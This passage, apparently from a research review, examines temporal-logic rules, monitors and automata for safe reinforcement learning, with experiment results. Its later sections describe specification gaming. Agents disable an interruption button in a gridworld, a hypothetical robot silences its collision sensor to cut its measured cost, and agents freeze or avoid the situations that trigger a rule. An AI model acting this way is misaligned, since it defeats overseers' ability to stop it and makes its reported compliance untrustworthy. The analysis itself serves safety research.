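Removing rules one at a time also had odd effects. The collision rate was 0.159 without the rule against collisions, lower than version B's rate with the rule. It was 0.275 without the rule against leaving the track and 0.207 without the rule against crossing lane markings. All three reduced versions completed at most 3.2% of the route. Zhang and colleagues conclude that balanced driving needs all the rules together, and the route figures fit that conclusion better than the collision figures do.

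Four other variants penalized only collisions and had no temporal rules. The one with the loosest setting completed 0.269 ± 0.297 of the route, a higher average than version B's. Since the spread is larger than the average, one of its three runs probably did far better than the others. Version B was much more consistent, which counts in its favour, but the comparison does not show that it needed temporal rules to make the progress it did.

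The recorded cost was sometimes a poor guide to how the car drove. The "ultra loose" variant had an average cost that rounded to 0.00 but a collision rate of 0.393. The "collision focused" variant also had a cost of 0.00, but its cars travelled an average distance of 0.07, compared with 12.79 for version B.

CARLA may not have been a demanding test of temporal logic. A program can detect a violation of any of the three rules in the removal experiment as it happens, without any record of earlier steps, so an ordinary cost function could handle them. The paper gives example formulas but no full list of the formulas, labels and weights used in either environment. Anyone who wanted to repeat the experiments, or find out which of these the two environments shared, would have to rely on the code Zhang and colleagues published.

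### One automaton in several benchmarks

In 2019, Quint and colleagues tested rule reuse more directly. They wrote rules as regular expressions, a notation for patterns in sequences, and compiled them into automata. A *translation function*, equivalent to a labelling function, turned each step of the environment into a symbol for the automaton to read.

A "no-dithering" rule forbids moving left, right, left and right in a row, or the reverse. Experiments used the same automaton for this rule in the Atari game Breakout and in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Breakout, the symbols came from the player's moves. In MuJoCo, the translation function read each joint of a simulated body separately and treated a negative action as "left" and a positive one as "right". Seaquest, a game in which the player also moves up and down, needed a broader rule against returning to the same place within four steps.

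With the settings that gave the fewest violations, Quint and colleagues cut violations per 100 steps from 0.12 to 0.0008 in Breakout and from 1.61 to 0.08 in Seaquest. In Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner in MuJoCo, violations fell from 83 to 17 per episode, but reward also fell from about 1,560 to 640. A weaker penalty gave 62 violations per episode and a reward of about 2,520. Penalizing jitter can therefore improve an agent's task performance, but too strong a penalty can reduce it.

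The penalties did not carry over. The largest penalty in the Atari games was 0.01 per violation, while the smallest nonzero penalty in MuJoCo was 1. The learning algorithms also differed. People had to supply new labels for each environment, as with the quantitative monitors of Adalat and Belardinelli.

The team kept more of the setup fixed in its experiments with Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds in which a robot must avoid hazards. It used the same translation function, rule against touching hazards and cost limit of 25 in 12 environments, which combined two robots (a simple point robot and a wheeled car) with three tasks at two levels of difficulty. The translation function sorted the reading for the nearest hazard into ten bands.

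With all of this unchanged, the results varied widely between environments. The constrained agent earned 94% as much reward as an unconstrained agent in one environment where the point robot had to push a box, but only 0.5% as much in one where the car had to reach a goal area. Part of the reason may be that a limit of 25 is easy to meet where hazards are rarely in the way and severe where they block most routes. A designer could copy the costs to all 12 environments, but the balance between caution and progress varied.

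Quint and colleagues designed these experiments to test whether a policy learns better when it can see the automaton's state. Agents that could see it incurred less cost over the whole of training in 11 of the 12 environments. In six of them, they also earned more reward by the end. The policy's input therefore matters as well as the cost, and PPO-LTL's comparisons with plain PPO changed both at once.

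The team also tried a filter that uses the automaton to check whether the agent's preferred action would break the rule and, if so, tries the next best one. The filter needs no model of the environment if the rule concerns only the agent's own actions and always permits at least one. While running, it reduced violations to zero in all the Atari tests. In Space Invaders, though, it did not teach agents to avoid violations. Agents that trained with the filter and then played without it broke a rule against repeated movements 14.6 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.9 times for ordinary agents.

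### The same limit for five formulas and three robots

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, avoid tuning a cost limit for each environment by applying the limit to a run's lowest safety margin instead of its total cost. They measure this margin with the robustness scores of signal temporal logic. A negative score means a violation whatever the units, so they use a limit of 0 for every task and call this choice "task-agnostic".

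The software first divides the automaton's transitions into two groups. Those leading to states from which the agent can no longer satisfy the formula determine what it must avoid at its current stage, and the rest determine which subgoals it should pursue. For example, if the rule is "stay out of the region until you reach the first goal", the region stops being forbidden once the agent reaches that goal.

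For each action, the agent learns to predict its future reward and the lowest safety margin that will follow. It then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted margin is above 0. The agent is rewarded only when the automaton accepts, so the method also uses *hindsight experience replay*, which treats a failed run as a successful example of reaching wherever the agent ended up.

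Manganaris and colleagues tested five formulas on three simulated robots: a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". They trained a separate policy for each of the 15 combinations, with five seeds and 5 million steps per policy. The table gives average success rates:

| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two goals in order | 84% | 100% | 99% |
| Reach two goals in any order | 99% | 93% | 99% |
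| Reach a goal and always avoid a region | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Avoid a region until reaching the first goal, then reach the second | 60% | 98% | 88% |
| Keep visiting two goals in order and always avoid a region | 63% | 83% | 78% |

In the last task, a run counted as a success if it completed at least one loop without entering the region. The 60% figure is an average over seeds that differed widely, with a standard deviation of 55 percentage points, so some policies evidently worked and others failed.

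When the researchers replaced the lowest margin with a discounted sum of costs, the average success rate on tasks with a safety rule fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of the four limits they tried for the summed cost (0, 10, 40 and 60). This is good evidence that the way a learner combines costs affects how much tuning it needs, although the comparison used their own learning algorithm and not the Lagrangian PPO of Zhang and colleagues.

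A limit of 0 still allows some risk because it applies to an average. Suppose that after some action, the robot's lowest margin is 0.5 in 90% of runs and −1, which breaks the rule, in the other 10%. The average is 0.35, so the action counts as safe. If the violations had a margin of −5 instead, the average would be −0.05 and the action would count as unsafe. The scale of the margins therefore still matters when the same action can have different outcomes.

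The experiments also included a method with a fixed penalty, the earlier *logical options framework*, which trains a separate skill for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step. It did well on the tasks without a forbidden region but succeeded in at most 15% of runs on the tasks with one. A reward-machine method that ended the episode at a violation succeeded in at most 4% of runs on the tasks with a forbidden region.

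The forbidden regions existed only in the formulas, so the robots could move through them freely. Manganaris and colleagues chose this design so that any avoidance would come from the feedback and not from a physical barrier. As a result, the three test environments differed mainly in the robot's body. The limit and the form of the rules carried over between bodies, but the experiments didn't test whether they would carry over from a warehouse to a hospital.

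### New formulas in a familiar environment

All the agents described so far had to train again for each formula. A delivery robot that already knows its way to the dock, the pharmacy and the laundry should follow a new rule about them without more training. *LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) achieved this on small maps by splitting learned policies into reusable skills.

Each skill has two conditions, one that holds while the skill runs and one that becomes true when it finishes. For a new formula, the software builds a reward machine and looks for a path to acceptance in which known skills can safely make every transition. It then runs those skills one after another, with no further training.

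The conditions matter because a skill can reach the right place by a forbidden route. Suppose an agent has learned to fetch an axe, and a new rule forbids touching wood until it has the axe. Its usual route may cross a cell containing wood. The method rejects the skill unless the skill's conditions rule out touching wood on the way. If no suitable skill remains, the agent stops and reports failure.

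Liu and colleagues used four Minecraft-like maps of 19 × 19 cells, where every move had a predictable result. After training on 50 formulas, agents satisfied more than 90% of 500 new ones and never broke a rule irreversibly. They did worst on formulas that banned visiting one object before another. A neural network trained on the same 50 formulas broke such rules about as often as an agent that moved at random.

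These skills are specific to one map. To estimate where each skill works, the software runs it repeatedly from every cell, and it must do this again for a new map. The policies inside the skills would probably need retraining too, because they learned the object locations on the old map.

A single neural network can also learn to follow many formulas. In DeepLTL, a method from 2025, the policy takes as input a sequence of labels that would lead the automaton to acceptance. For "go to red, then green", the sequence contains a label with "red" followed by one with "green". When the formula changes, the same policy receives a new sequence. In tests on several discrete and continuous environments, the policy satisfied a wide range of new formulas without retraining, including some that the agent has to keep satisfying forever.

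The public code, *deep-ltl*, compiles formulas into automata with the program Rabinizer 4. As in PPO-LTL, the compiler works for any environment, but the user trains the model on a particular one. A policy trained among coloured zones learns to reach "green" in that world, and the automaton contains no information about how to reach "dock" in a hospital.

Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) point out in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* that existing methods of this kind also do poorly when several propositions can be true at once and affect each other. For the delivery robot, "dock" and "person nearby" might both be true, which may change the right way to approach the dock. They propose a new way of representing formulas for such cases.

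New safety rules are harder to handle than new goals. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many earlier methods for reusing skills or goal-reaching policies need a separate skill for every transition of the automaton or a separate policy for every safety rule, except for limited classes of rules. A robot that can visit its known destinations in any order may therefore still need training to avoid a new kind of hazard on the way.

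### Trained policies on real robots

There is little evidence that a trained policy works in a new environment. In both examples here, researchers trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a real robot, but they had built the simulation to match the room or cabinet where the robot would work.

Liu and colleagues used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a mock household divided into 25 grid cells. It learned two tasks in simulation, including fetching a book before going to a particular desk. It then completed eight new fetch-and-deliver tasks and correctly refused two for which it lacked a safe skill. The learned policy decided only how to move between cells. A separate vision model found the objects, and the manufacturer's software planned the movements of the body and gripper.

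Manganaris and colleagues trained a policy for a robot arm that had to visit three points in a storage cabinet without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and then on a real arm. The simulation's geometry matched the real cabinet exactly. They list differences between simulation and reality, and incomplete information about the robot's surroundings, as problems for future work.

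These demonstrations show that a policy trained with simulated movement can still work with real movement when the map stays the same. Neither experiment tested whether a policy trained in one building works in another with a different layout.

### Agents that use language

Automata have recently also provided rewards for language-model agents, which act by writing text or calling software tools. *GLARE*, a 2026 paper, adds these rewards to *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a training method in which a model attempts the same task several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the group. As with PPO, the model learns little when every attempt in a batch fails.

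The method extracts events from the model's attempts, turns them into symbols, translates these into LTL formulas, and compiles the formulas into automata. As the agent works, it gets a reward when the automaton's state shows progress. The formulas come from events in the agents' own runs, whereas a PPO-LTL user starts with a written rule. The reusable part is therefore the procedure for building formulas. A mistake in extracting events could change the formula as well as the trace.

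The tests used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The method improved the success rate by 12.1% over GRPO alone and by 8.1% over a method in which another language model scores the attempts. It needed 15% of that second method's computation. These results come from one environment, so they don't show whether the same symbols or formulas would help elsewhere.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) starts from written rules about how an agent should use its tools. A rule might require the agent to check a customer's identity before issuing a refund. The same rule can be used to score a finished run, block a tool call before it happens, or provide a reward for further training. This reuses the rule at different stages of a system's life, but in the same environment.

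Labels may be easier to obtain for an agent that calls tools than for a robot, because a log of tool calls records which tool the agent used and when. It is harder to label what a call achieved. For example, when the log shows that the agent ran an identity check, someone still has to decide whether an inconclusive result counts as "checked".

### What a programmer saves

Reuse most clearly saves work in writing and checking the rules. A team that has an automaton for "after an alarm, return to the dock" can test it on example traces and use it with any learning algorithm. Quint and colleagues note that software can also verify properties of such a rule before training. With a separate monitor for each rule, an engineer can see whether a robot that exceeded its cost limit was colliding or ignoring alarms, which a single handwritten penalty wouldn't show.

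Running the monitors adds little training time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, PPO-LTL's training runs in ZonesEnv took 235 seconds, compared with 226 for plain PPO. In CARLA, they took about 43 minutes, 21 seconds longer than plain PPO's, which is well within the variation between runs.

Tuning can take far more time than the monitors add. The experiments on settings and rules in CARLA covered 20 variants. Searching that many with three seeds each, at the same training time per run, would take about 43 hours. The monitors' 21 extra seconds per run would account for only about 20 minutes of that. The timings leave out the work of writing labels for a new environment.

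No experiment here has isolated the benefit that matters most for the claim about diverse environments, which is not having to tune costs for each one. To do so, researchers would need to train agents in several environments with reliable labels, using a formula that requires memory and keeping its cost values and budget fixed. They would then compare how often these agents satisfy the formula with how often agents with costs tuned for each environment do. The Safety Gym tests by Quint and colleagues come closest, since they used one rule and one limit in 12 environments, but the rule was simply to avoid touching hazards, and they had no tuned limits for comparison.

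## Satisfying the rule without doing what it was written for

An agent can satisfy a formula on every run and still not do what the formula's author wanted. Researchers call behaviour that meets a stated objective but defeats its purpose *specification gaming*. Li and colleagues motivate their robustness rewards with an example from earlier work, in which a robot rewarded each time it clears up a mess in an office may learn to make messes so that it can clear them up. With a hand-written reward, a higher total need not mean better compliance with the requirements behind it. Temporal logic looks like a defence against this problem because software computes the reward from the formula, so that a higher total corresponds to better compliance with the formula.

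A temporal-logic rule can avoid giving a cleaning robot extra reward for making messes. The rule $G(\text{mess} \rightarrow F\,\text{clean})$ requires every mess to be cleaned up eventually. A robot that empties a bin onto the floor and then tidies up satisfies it, but so does a robot that leaves the bin alone, and further messes earn nothing extra. If the office manager instead writes $F\,\text{pickup}$, "pick up some litter at some point", a robot in an office that is already tidy can satisfy the formula only by dropping litter first.

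The argument for logic therefore needs three premises: the formula states what its author wants, the labels report the facts correctly, and the learner maximises the chance of satisfying the formula. Discounted costs often break the last of these, and robustness can break it too. Suppose a hospital robot must drive slower than 0.5 m/s whenever it is within 1 m of a patient. Li and colleagues define the robustness of "if … then" as the larger of two numbers, the margin by which the condition is false and the margin by which the response is true:

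| Behaviour | Margin of "not within 1 m" | Margin of "slower than 0.5 m/s" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes at 0.8 m, driving at 0.2 m/s | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stays 5 m away, driving at 2 m/s | 4.0 | −1.5 | 4.0 |

Both robots satisfy the rule. A robot within half a metre of a patient can score at most 0.5, which it gets by standing still, while the score for staying away is limited only by the size of the building. A robot meant to bring patients their medicine therefore scores highest by avoiding them.

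The remaining premises fail in several ways, even when the learner satisfies the formula perfectly.

### A clause that the agent never triggers

A conditional rule holds automatically if its condition never occurs, which is the simplest case of vacuous satisfaction. Bacchiani built an audit to detect it. His main example uses FrozenLake, a standard grid with holes that the agent must avoid on its way to a goal, and the formula

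$$\varphi = F\,\text{goal} \;\wedge\; G\,\neg\text{hole} \;\wedge\; G(\text{act} \rightarrow F\,\text{reset}).$$

The rule requires an agent that enters the cell labelled "act" to visit "reset" later. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One passes through "act" and then "reset", and the other never enters "act". Both satisfy the rule and earn the same task reward, but only the first shows the agent visiting "reset" after "act".

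The audit separates the two paths with a counterfactual test that replaces "reset" with "false", as if resetting were impossible. The last clause then becomes $G\,\neg\text{act}$, because an agent that enters "act" could never meet its obligation. The path that avoids "act" still satisfies this stronger formula, so its success didn't depend on "reset", whereas the path through "act" fails because it relied on "reset".

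*Conditional vacuity* turns this into a score for a whole policy. Write $\varphi^+$ for the strengthened formula and $\tau$ for a run of policy $\pi$. The vacuity of the audited part $\psi$, here "reset", is

$$V_\psi(\pi) = 1 - \Pr\big[\tau \text{ breaks } \varphi^+ \;\big|\; \tau \text{ satisfies } \varphi\big].$$

Every run that satisfies $\varphi^+$ also satisfies $\varphi$, so the score equals the probability of satisfying $\varphi^+$ divided by the probability of satisfying $\varphi$. If a policy satisfies $\varphi$ on 80% of all runs, and does so without entering "act" on 60% of all runs, its vacuity score is 0.75. A policy that never satisfies $\varphi$ has no score because it has no successful runs to examine.

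A high vacuity score may result from the environment rather than the policy. On a map with no route through "act", every successful policy has a vacuity of 1. Bacchiani therefore calculates an *environmental floor*, the lowest vacuity of any policy whose satisfaction probability reaches a chosen level. In his FrozenLake example the floor is 0, so any unused clause there results from the learned policy.

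He trained 50 agents with each of three rewards. For each policy, he then took the other learned policies that closely matched it in satisfaction and task reward, and calculated how far its vacuity exceeded their average:

| Training reward | Mean excess vacuity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on acceptance only | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 |
| Acceptance with shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |
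| Task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 |

When agents were rewarded only for acceptance, the excess was positive in 44 of 50 training runs. These figures are relative to the other policies, so they sum to about zero. If all the policies belong to one comparison group, the gap between the first two rows means agents rewarded only for acceptance left the clause unused about 40 percentage points more often than agents trained with shaping.

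The two rewards have the same best policies, so the gap comes from which of those policies each learner happened to find. Bacchiani checked the result with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, and with a second learning algorithm. The result still covers only one formula on one small grid, and shaping may not reduce vacuity elsewhere.

In his version of Taxi, an agent must pick up and deliver a passenger and, if a maintenance warning appears, later visit a maintenance location. Every learned policy satisfied the formula but avoided the warning, so the results don't show whether any of them would go for maintenance.

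An unused clause is sometimes what the rule's author intended. Under the rule "report any vase you break", the best robot breaks no vases and reports nothing. But a robot that avoids people defeats the purpose of the rule "help anyone who asks". The two formulas have the same structure, so a person has to decide whether avoiding the condition is acceptable. In another of Bacchiani's tasks, agents could collect coffee and mail in either order, and each order went unused in about half of the policies, which is harmless because the formula allowed both.

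### Making the condition impossible

An agent can also satisfy a conditional rule by preventing its condition from being met. Researchers have studied this mostly in *synthesis*, where software computes a strategy from a formula and a model of the environment instead of learning by trial and error. The formula often has the form "if the environment keeps these assumptions, the system keeps these guarantees". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares such a formula to a coach's promise to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

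One formal example is a system that must grant every request in the next step. It may assume that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. If the system never grants anything, nobody may make a second request. Requests then stop coming, which violates the first assumption and makes the whole formula true.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that existing synthesis tools regularly produce strategies that satisfy "the letter of the specification but not its intent". In their example, two robots share a six-cell maze with a narrow middle passage. The software controls one robot, which must keep visiting two corners if the other robot keeps visiting the other two. The intended solution is for the robots to take turns in the passage. One tool, slugs, instead moved its robot permanently into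 one of the other robot's corners. The other robot could then no longer visit both of its corners, so the controlled robot did not have to visit its own.

A learner rewarded for satisfying this formula has no reason to prefer taking turns, because both strategies satisfy it with certainty. Majumdar and colleagues add the requirement that, at every point in a run, the other robot must still be able to satisfy its assumption. They show that no formula about individual traces can express this requirement. If the other robot stays away from its corner, the trace looks the same whether it was blocked or went elsewhere by choice.

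A monitor computes costs from the trace alone, so no automaton can penalize blocking in general if the labels record only where the robots are. A programmer could add a label for "the other robot's route is open", but computing it would require a map and a search over possible moves. Majumdar and colleagues put that search into the synthesis algorithm, which requires a model of the game.

Another response is to rank the outcomes. Bloem and colleagues describe a scheme that gives 2 whenever the system keeps its guarantees, 1 if both sides fail, and 0 if only the system fails. They use the numbers only to show an order of preference, but the sizes of the numbers affect what a learner chooses if it maximises an average. Suppose that cooperating lets the robot keep its guarantee 40% of the time and leaves it as the only one to fail the rest of the time, while blocking the other robot always makes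 both fail. Cooperating averages 0.8 and blocking averages 1, so the learner blocks the other robot.

### A light that turns green by itself

Zhang and colleagues give a traffic rule as an example of what temporal logic can express. In words, the rule is to stop at a red light until it turns green. Their formula is

$$G(\text{intersection} \rightarrow F\,\text{green}),$$

which they describe as requiring that a green light eventually follows entry into an intersection. A car that drives through on red satisfies it, because the light turns green later anyway. The formula makes a demand on the light and almost none on the driver.

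A formula for the intended rule has to refer to the moment of entry:

$$G\big((\neg\text{intersection} \wedge X\,\text{intersection}) \rightarrow X\,\text{green}\big).$$

If the car is outside the intersection at one step and inside it at the next, the light must be green at the second step. This is a safety rule, so a monitor can detect a violation immediately. The simpler formula $G(\text{intersection} \rightarrow \text{green})$ would also penalize a car that entered on green and was still crossing when the light changed.

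| Run | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Car waits and enters on green | satisfied | satisfied |
| Car enters on red, and the light later turns green | satisfied | broken |
| Car enters on green and is still inside when the light turns red, then green again | satisfied | satisfied |
| Car enters on red, and the run ends before the light changes | broken | broken |

The conversion to costs can partly hide the mistake. PPO-LTL adds a cost at each step until the agent meets a goal-oriented requirement. At 0.1 per step, a car that enters the intersection 30 steps before the light turns green incurs a cost of 3.0, while one that enters two steps before incurs 0.2. The learner therefore has some reason to stop at a light that has just turned red, but very little to wait for one that is about to turn green.

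Zhang and colleagues don't list red-light violations among those they measured in the driving simulator, so the formula appears to be only an illustration. But it shows how easily a formula can differ from the sentence it translates, even in a paper on the subject.

Bacchiani's vacuity score does not catch this error. Replacing "green" with "false" turns the published formula into "never enter an intersection", which the car violates, so the score counts the clause as used. The error can be caught by replacing "green" with "true", which makes the clause trivial, and checking whether any policy's runs get a different verdict. If the light always turns green before the run ends, no verdict changes, so the clause has no effect in that town. Bacchiani uses a comparison of this kind to reject unsuitable experiments.

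### Keeping every safety rule by standing still

A robot can obey most rules that begin with "never" by staying at its dock. Zhang and colleagues say that TIRL-PPO, one of their comparison methods, has the "freezing robot problem" because its cars survived for thousands of steps at almost no speed. The label fits the cars' speed better than their progress, since they completed more of the route than plain PPO's cars. One variant of PPO-LTL, the paper's own method, is a clearer example, with cars that hardly moved.

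Reporting violations per step, as Zhang and colleagues do, can make inactivity look like an improvement. A car that hits something once in its first 100 steps has a violation rate of 1%. If it then parks for 900 steps, the rate falls to 0.1%, although its driving has not improved.

Adding $F\,\text{deliver}$ to the formula prevents a robot from satisfying it by staying at the dock, but a constrained learner can still lower its cost by staying there. Suppose every route to the customer has a 15% chance of a collision and the budget is 0.1 collisions per run on average. The best policy within the budget attempts two deliveries out of three and stays at the dock the rest of the time. That may be the right decision if the routes really are dangerous, but someone who sees only that the robot met its collision budget would not know that a third of the parcels never left.

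### Harms that no proposition names

After delivering its parcel, the robot has to wait somewhere. If it waits in front of a fire door, it still satisfies the delivery formula, because none of the formula's propositions mentions doors. A constrained learner isn't penalized for a harm that has no label, so it will cause any amount of that harm for the slightest gain in reward.

When a formula does name the harm, logic can make a large difference. The best evidence is Bacchiani's experiment with Safe Interruptibility, another of DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds. A supervisor may interrupt the agent on its way to a goal, and the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. The audit formula is

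$$F\,\text{goal} \;\wedge\; G\,\neg\text{button\_pressed}.$$

Agents trained on the task reward alone pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs. Agents trained on the formula never pressed it, with or without shaping. They satisfied the formula half the time, which is the highest probability possible in that environment.

In another published task, a controller has to keep a water tank from overflowing or running dry without switching its valve too often. The best policy for the task reward satisfied the formula less often in exchange for higher reward, while policies trained with a monitor satisfied it on nearly every run. In both tasks, the formula added a requirement that the ordinary reward had left out or given too little weight.

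The interruption result depends on the clause about the button. If the formula were only $F\,\text{goal}$, pressing the button to disable the interruption would let the agent reach the goal more often, so maximising satisfaction would lead it to press the button, as the task reward did. The clause also covers only the button, so the formula would allow the agent to prevent interruption by locking the supervisor out of the room, if it could.

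The designer presumably wants the supervisor to be able to stop the agent at any time. Like Majumdar and colleagues' requirement, this concerns what could happen next. A run in which nobody tries to interrupt the agent looks the same whether or not an attempt would have worked. A programmer can forbid known ways of disabling the switch, or add a label for whether the switch works, but has to think of each in advance.

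### Changing the label instead of the fact

The labelling function relies on sensors, and the agent's actions may affect those sensors. The agent can then reduce its cost by causing labelling errors, whereas the errors considered so far happen regardless of its goal.

Suppose the robot collides on 10% of trips, each collision has a cost of 1, and the multiplier is 0.5, so the expected penalty is 0.05 per trip. Suppose also that the robot can silence its contact sensor by wedging foam under the bumper, and that the detour to fetch the foam reduces its reward by 0.02. The learner then does better with the foam. The trace satisfies $G\,\neg\text{collision}$ on every run, the measured cost drops to zero, and the multiplier falls. If alarms share the same multiplier, the penalty for ignoring them falls too.

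In Bacchiani's grid worlds the labels come directly from the true state, so his agents had no such option. The closest evidence comes from *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, where some agents earned high predicted rewards but low true ones. They exploited errors in a trained network without altering any sensor, so they show only that learners can follow a faulty signal even when it doesn't match the facts.

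An engineer can make tampering harder by taking labels from equipment that the robot can't reach, such as a ceiling camera. Adding a clause such as $G\,\neg\text{sensor\_covered}$ gives weaker protection, because it works only if the robot can't change the $\text{sensor\_covered}$ label.

### Equal satisfaction rates in different buildings

A policy can satisfy a rule in one environment by avoiding the situation the rule covers, even if that situation is unavoidable in another environment. Suppose a delivery robot must return to its dock after every alarm, and an alarm rings whenever it crosses a light beam. The warehouse has two aisles, only one of which has a beam. A policy that always takes the aisle without the beam and a policy that returns to the dock after every alarm both satisfy the rule on 100% of runs there. The hospital has only one corridor, with a beam across it, so the robot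 will have to return to the dock on every trip. Only the policy that returned to the dock in the warehouse has shown that it can do this.

The traffic formula behaves the same way. In a town where the lights run on a fixed cycle, every light turns green eventually, so the formula hardly restricts the car. But if a second town's lights stay red until a sensor detects a waiting car, a driver who crosses on red and leaves may break the formula, because nothing makes the light change. A clause that had no effect in the first town now affects how the car should drive, even though the formula and the labels are the same.

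Anyone who reuses a formula in a new environment therefore needs more than its satisfaction rate from the old one. The vacuity score and the environmental floor depend on the map, so an auditor must recalculate them for the new environment. If the floor falls from 1 to 0, the clause can now affect behaviour, and the old results don't show how well the agent will handle it.

### Why deleting a clause and retraining often proves nothing

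Bacchiani proves that removing a clause, training again and comparing the two policies can mislead about whether the clause influenced training. Let $\varphi_{\text{strong}}$ be a formula that implies $\varphi_{\text{weak}}$, as the full FrozenLake formula implies the version without the reset clause. If some policy satisfies $\varphi_{\text{strong}}$ with probability 1, it also satisfies $\varphi_{\text{weak}}$ with probability 1, so it is an optimal policy for both formulas when the agent earns its reward on acceptance, with or without his form of shaping.

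In FrozenLake, the path through "act" and "reset" and the path that avoids "act" are both optimal, with or without the clause. If agents trained with and without the clause take different paths, the difference may be due to chance. If they take the same path, the clause may still have influenced how the agent trained with it learned.

The theorem applies only if some policy satisfies the stronger formula with certainty. In Safe Interruptibility, no such policy exists, and removing the clause about the button changes which policy is best, so the comparison would be informative there. The theorem also doesn't cover PPO-LTL's removal experiments, in which the agents earned a separate reward for driving.

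Some deletions fail for a simpler reason. In $G(\text{act} \rightarrow F\,\text{reset})$, replacing "reset" with "true" or "act" with "false" makes the clause trivially true. Both changes give the same formula, so retraining on it can't show which part mattered. Bacchiani calls this a collision. He checked 173 published task specifications and found 4,526 occurrences of subformulas that one might weaken this way. Only 631 (14%) passed his syntactic screen, and the theorem can still apply to those.

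A better experiment compares two formulas that have no best policy in common. Bacchiani trained 50 agents to reach the FrozenLake goal through "act" and 50 to reach it without entering "act". Every agent learned its own objective, and the cells the two groups visited differed by more than 20 times the threshold for chance. This confirms that a formula can influence training, but it doesn't show whether the reset clause did.

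### Forcing the condition to occur

When a policy satisfies a formula without triggering one of its clauses, Bacchiani recommends tests that make the clause's condition true. An engineer can start the agent in the "act" cell, or ring the alarm, and observe what it does. If alarms occur on 1% of ordinary runs, 1,000 runs contain about ten alarms. Even if the agent responds correctly to all ten, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 forced alarms and no failures, the upper limit is about 0.3%.

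The engineer should make the condition occur in the environment rather than change the formula. Adding $F\,\text{act}$ to the formula would also make the agent use the reset clause, but, as in the office robot example, it would reward the agent for creating the situation that the clause was meant to clean up.

Forced tests can put the agent in situations it would never reach in practice, where a failure may not matter. They also cover only the conditions in the formula, so they don't reveal the blocked fire door. An auditor can estimate a vacuity score for a large system by sampling runs, but can calculate Bacchiani's exact floor only for a small environment. Bacchiani acknowledges that larger environments would need statistical approximations.

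### Letting software tighten the formula

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, software that automatically revises specifications for tasks made of stages such as "reach this region while avoiding that one". If the learned policy for a stage succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec analyzes the policy's runs and tries four changes in order: shrinking the target or enlarging the region to avoid, adding a waypoint, restricting the starting region, and adding another route. The paper proves that every run that satisfies the revised specification also satisfies the original.

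In a world of nine rooms, one target region included a trap from which the agent couldn't continue. Removing the trap from the target raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In another test, steering the agent away from a dangerous passage raised the success rate from 30% to 75%. On a specification for 100 rooms, AutoSpec improved one learning algorithm's success rate from nearly 0% to about 60%. It could not help a second algorithm, which had produced no successful runs for AutoSpec to learn from in some stages.

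These results concern rules that are hard to satisfy, but a gamed rule is often easy to satisfy. Ambadkar and colleagues set the threshold at 99%, and an agent that avoids every alarm satisfies the alarm clause on 100% of runs, so AutoSpec would change nothing. AutoSpec also judges success by the original specification, so it can detect that a passage leads to failure but not that waiting in front of a fire door is harmful. Because it only makes rules stricter, it can't repair a rule that requires the wrong thing, such as one that requires a robot to return to a dock behind a closed fire door.

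If a stage falls below the threshold, the revision may build the unwanted behaviour into the rule. AutoSpec shrinks a target to the part that successful runs reached. If those runs all avoided one side of a room because alarms ring there, the new target may leave that side out.

### Learning the rule from people

A designer can demonstrate a task to the robot and let software infer the rule instead of writing a formula. Cho and colleagues' method alternates between two steps. First, a genetic algorithm repeatedly modifies and recombines candidate formulas to search for one that every demonstration satisfies and that as many of the earlier policies' runs as possible violate. Then a constrained learner searches for the policy with the highest reward under that formula, and that policy's runs become new counterexamples.

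This approach can capture requirements that people follow without stating them, and it directly targets gaming. If an early policy ignores alarms and the demonstrators respond to them, a formula that requires a response scores better than one that doesn't. But if no demonstrator ever encounters an alarm, "never cause an alarm" and "return to the dock after an alarm" fit the demonstrations equally well. The search also favors short formulas, so it tends to drop clauses that don't exclude any earlier run.

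One of the learned formulas shows how small the difference can look. In a navigation task, the true rule was to stay away from red always, and away from blue until reaching green:

$$G\,\text{far\_from\_red} \;\wedge\; (\text{far\_from\_blue}\; U\; \text{green}).$$

Apart from slightly different distances, the method learned

$$(G\,\text{far\_from\_red} \;\wedge\; \text{far\_from\_blue})\; U\; \text{green}.$$

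The learned rule and the true rule agree on every run that starts outside the green region. If a run starts inside it, the "until" is satisfied at once, and the learned rule no longer forbids red. Policies trained under the learned rule broke the true rule on only 1.3% of the test runs that Cho and colleagues examined, so the flaw would be easy to miss.

Policies trained on other learned rules did less well, breaking the true rule on up to 32.5% of runs in the training environments, although the competing methods did worse. Cho and colleagues could calculate these rates because they had written the true rules themselves, which a designer relying on demonstrations has not done. They also gave the software the measurements that the true rules depended on, such as the distances to the coloured regions. A hospital using this method would still have to decide which measurements to include, such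 as the robot's distance to the fire door.
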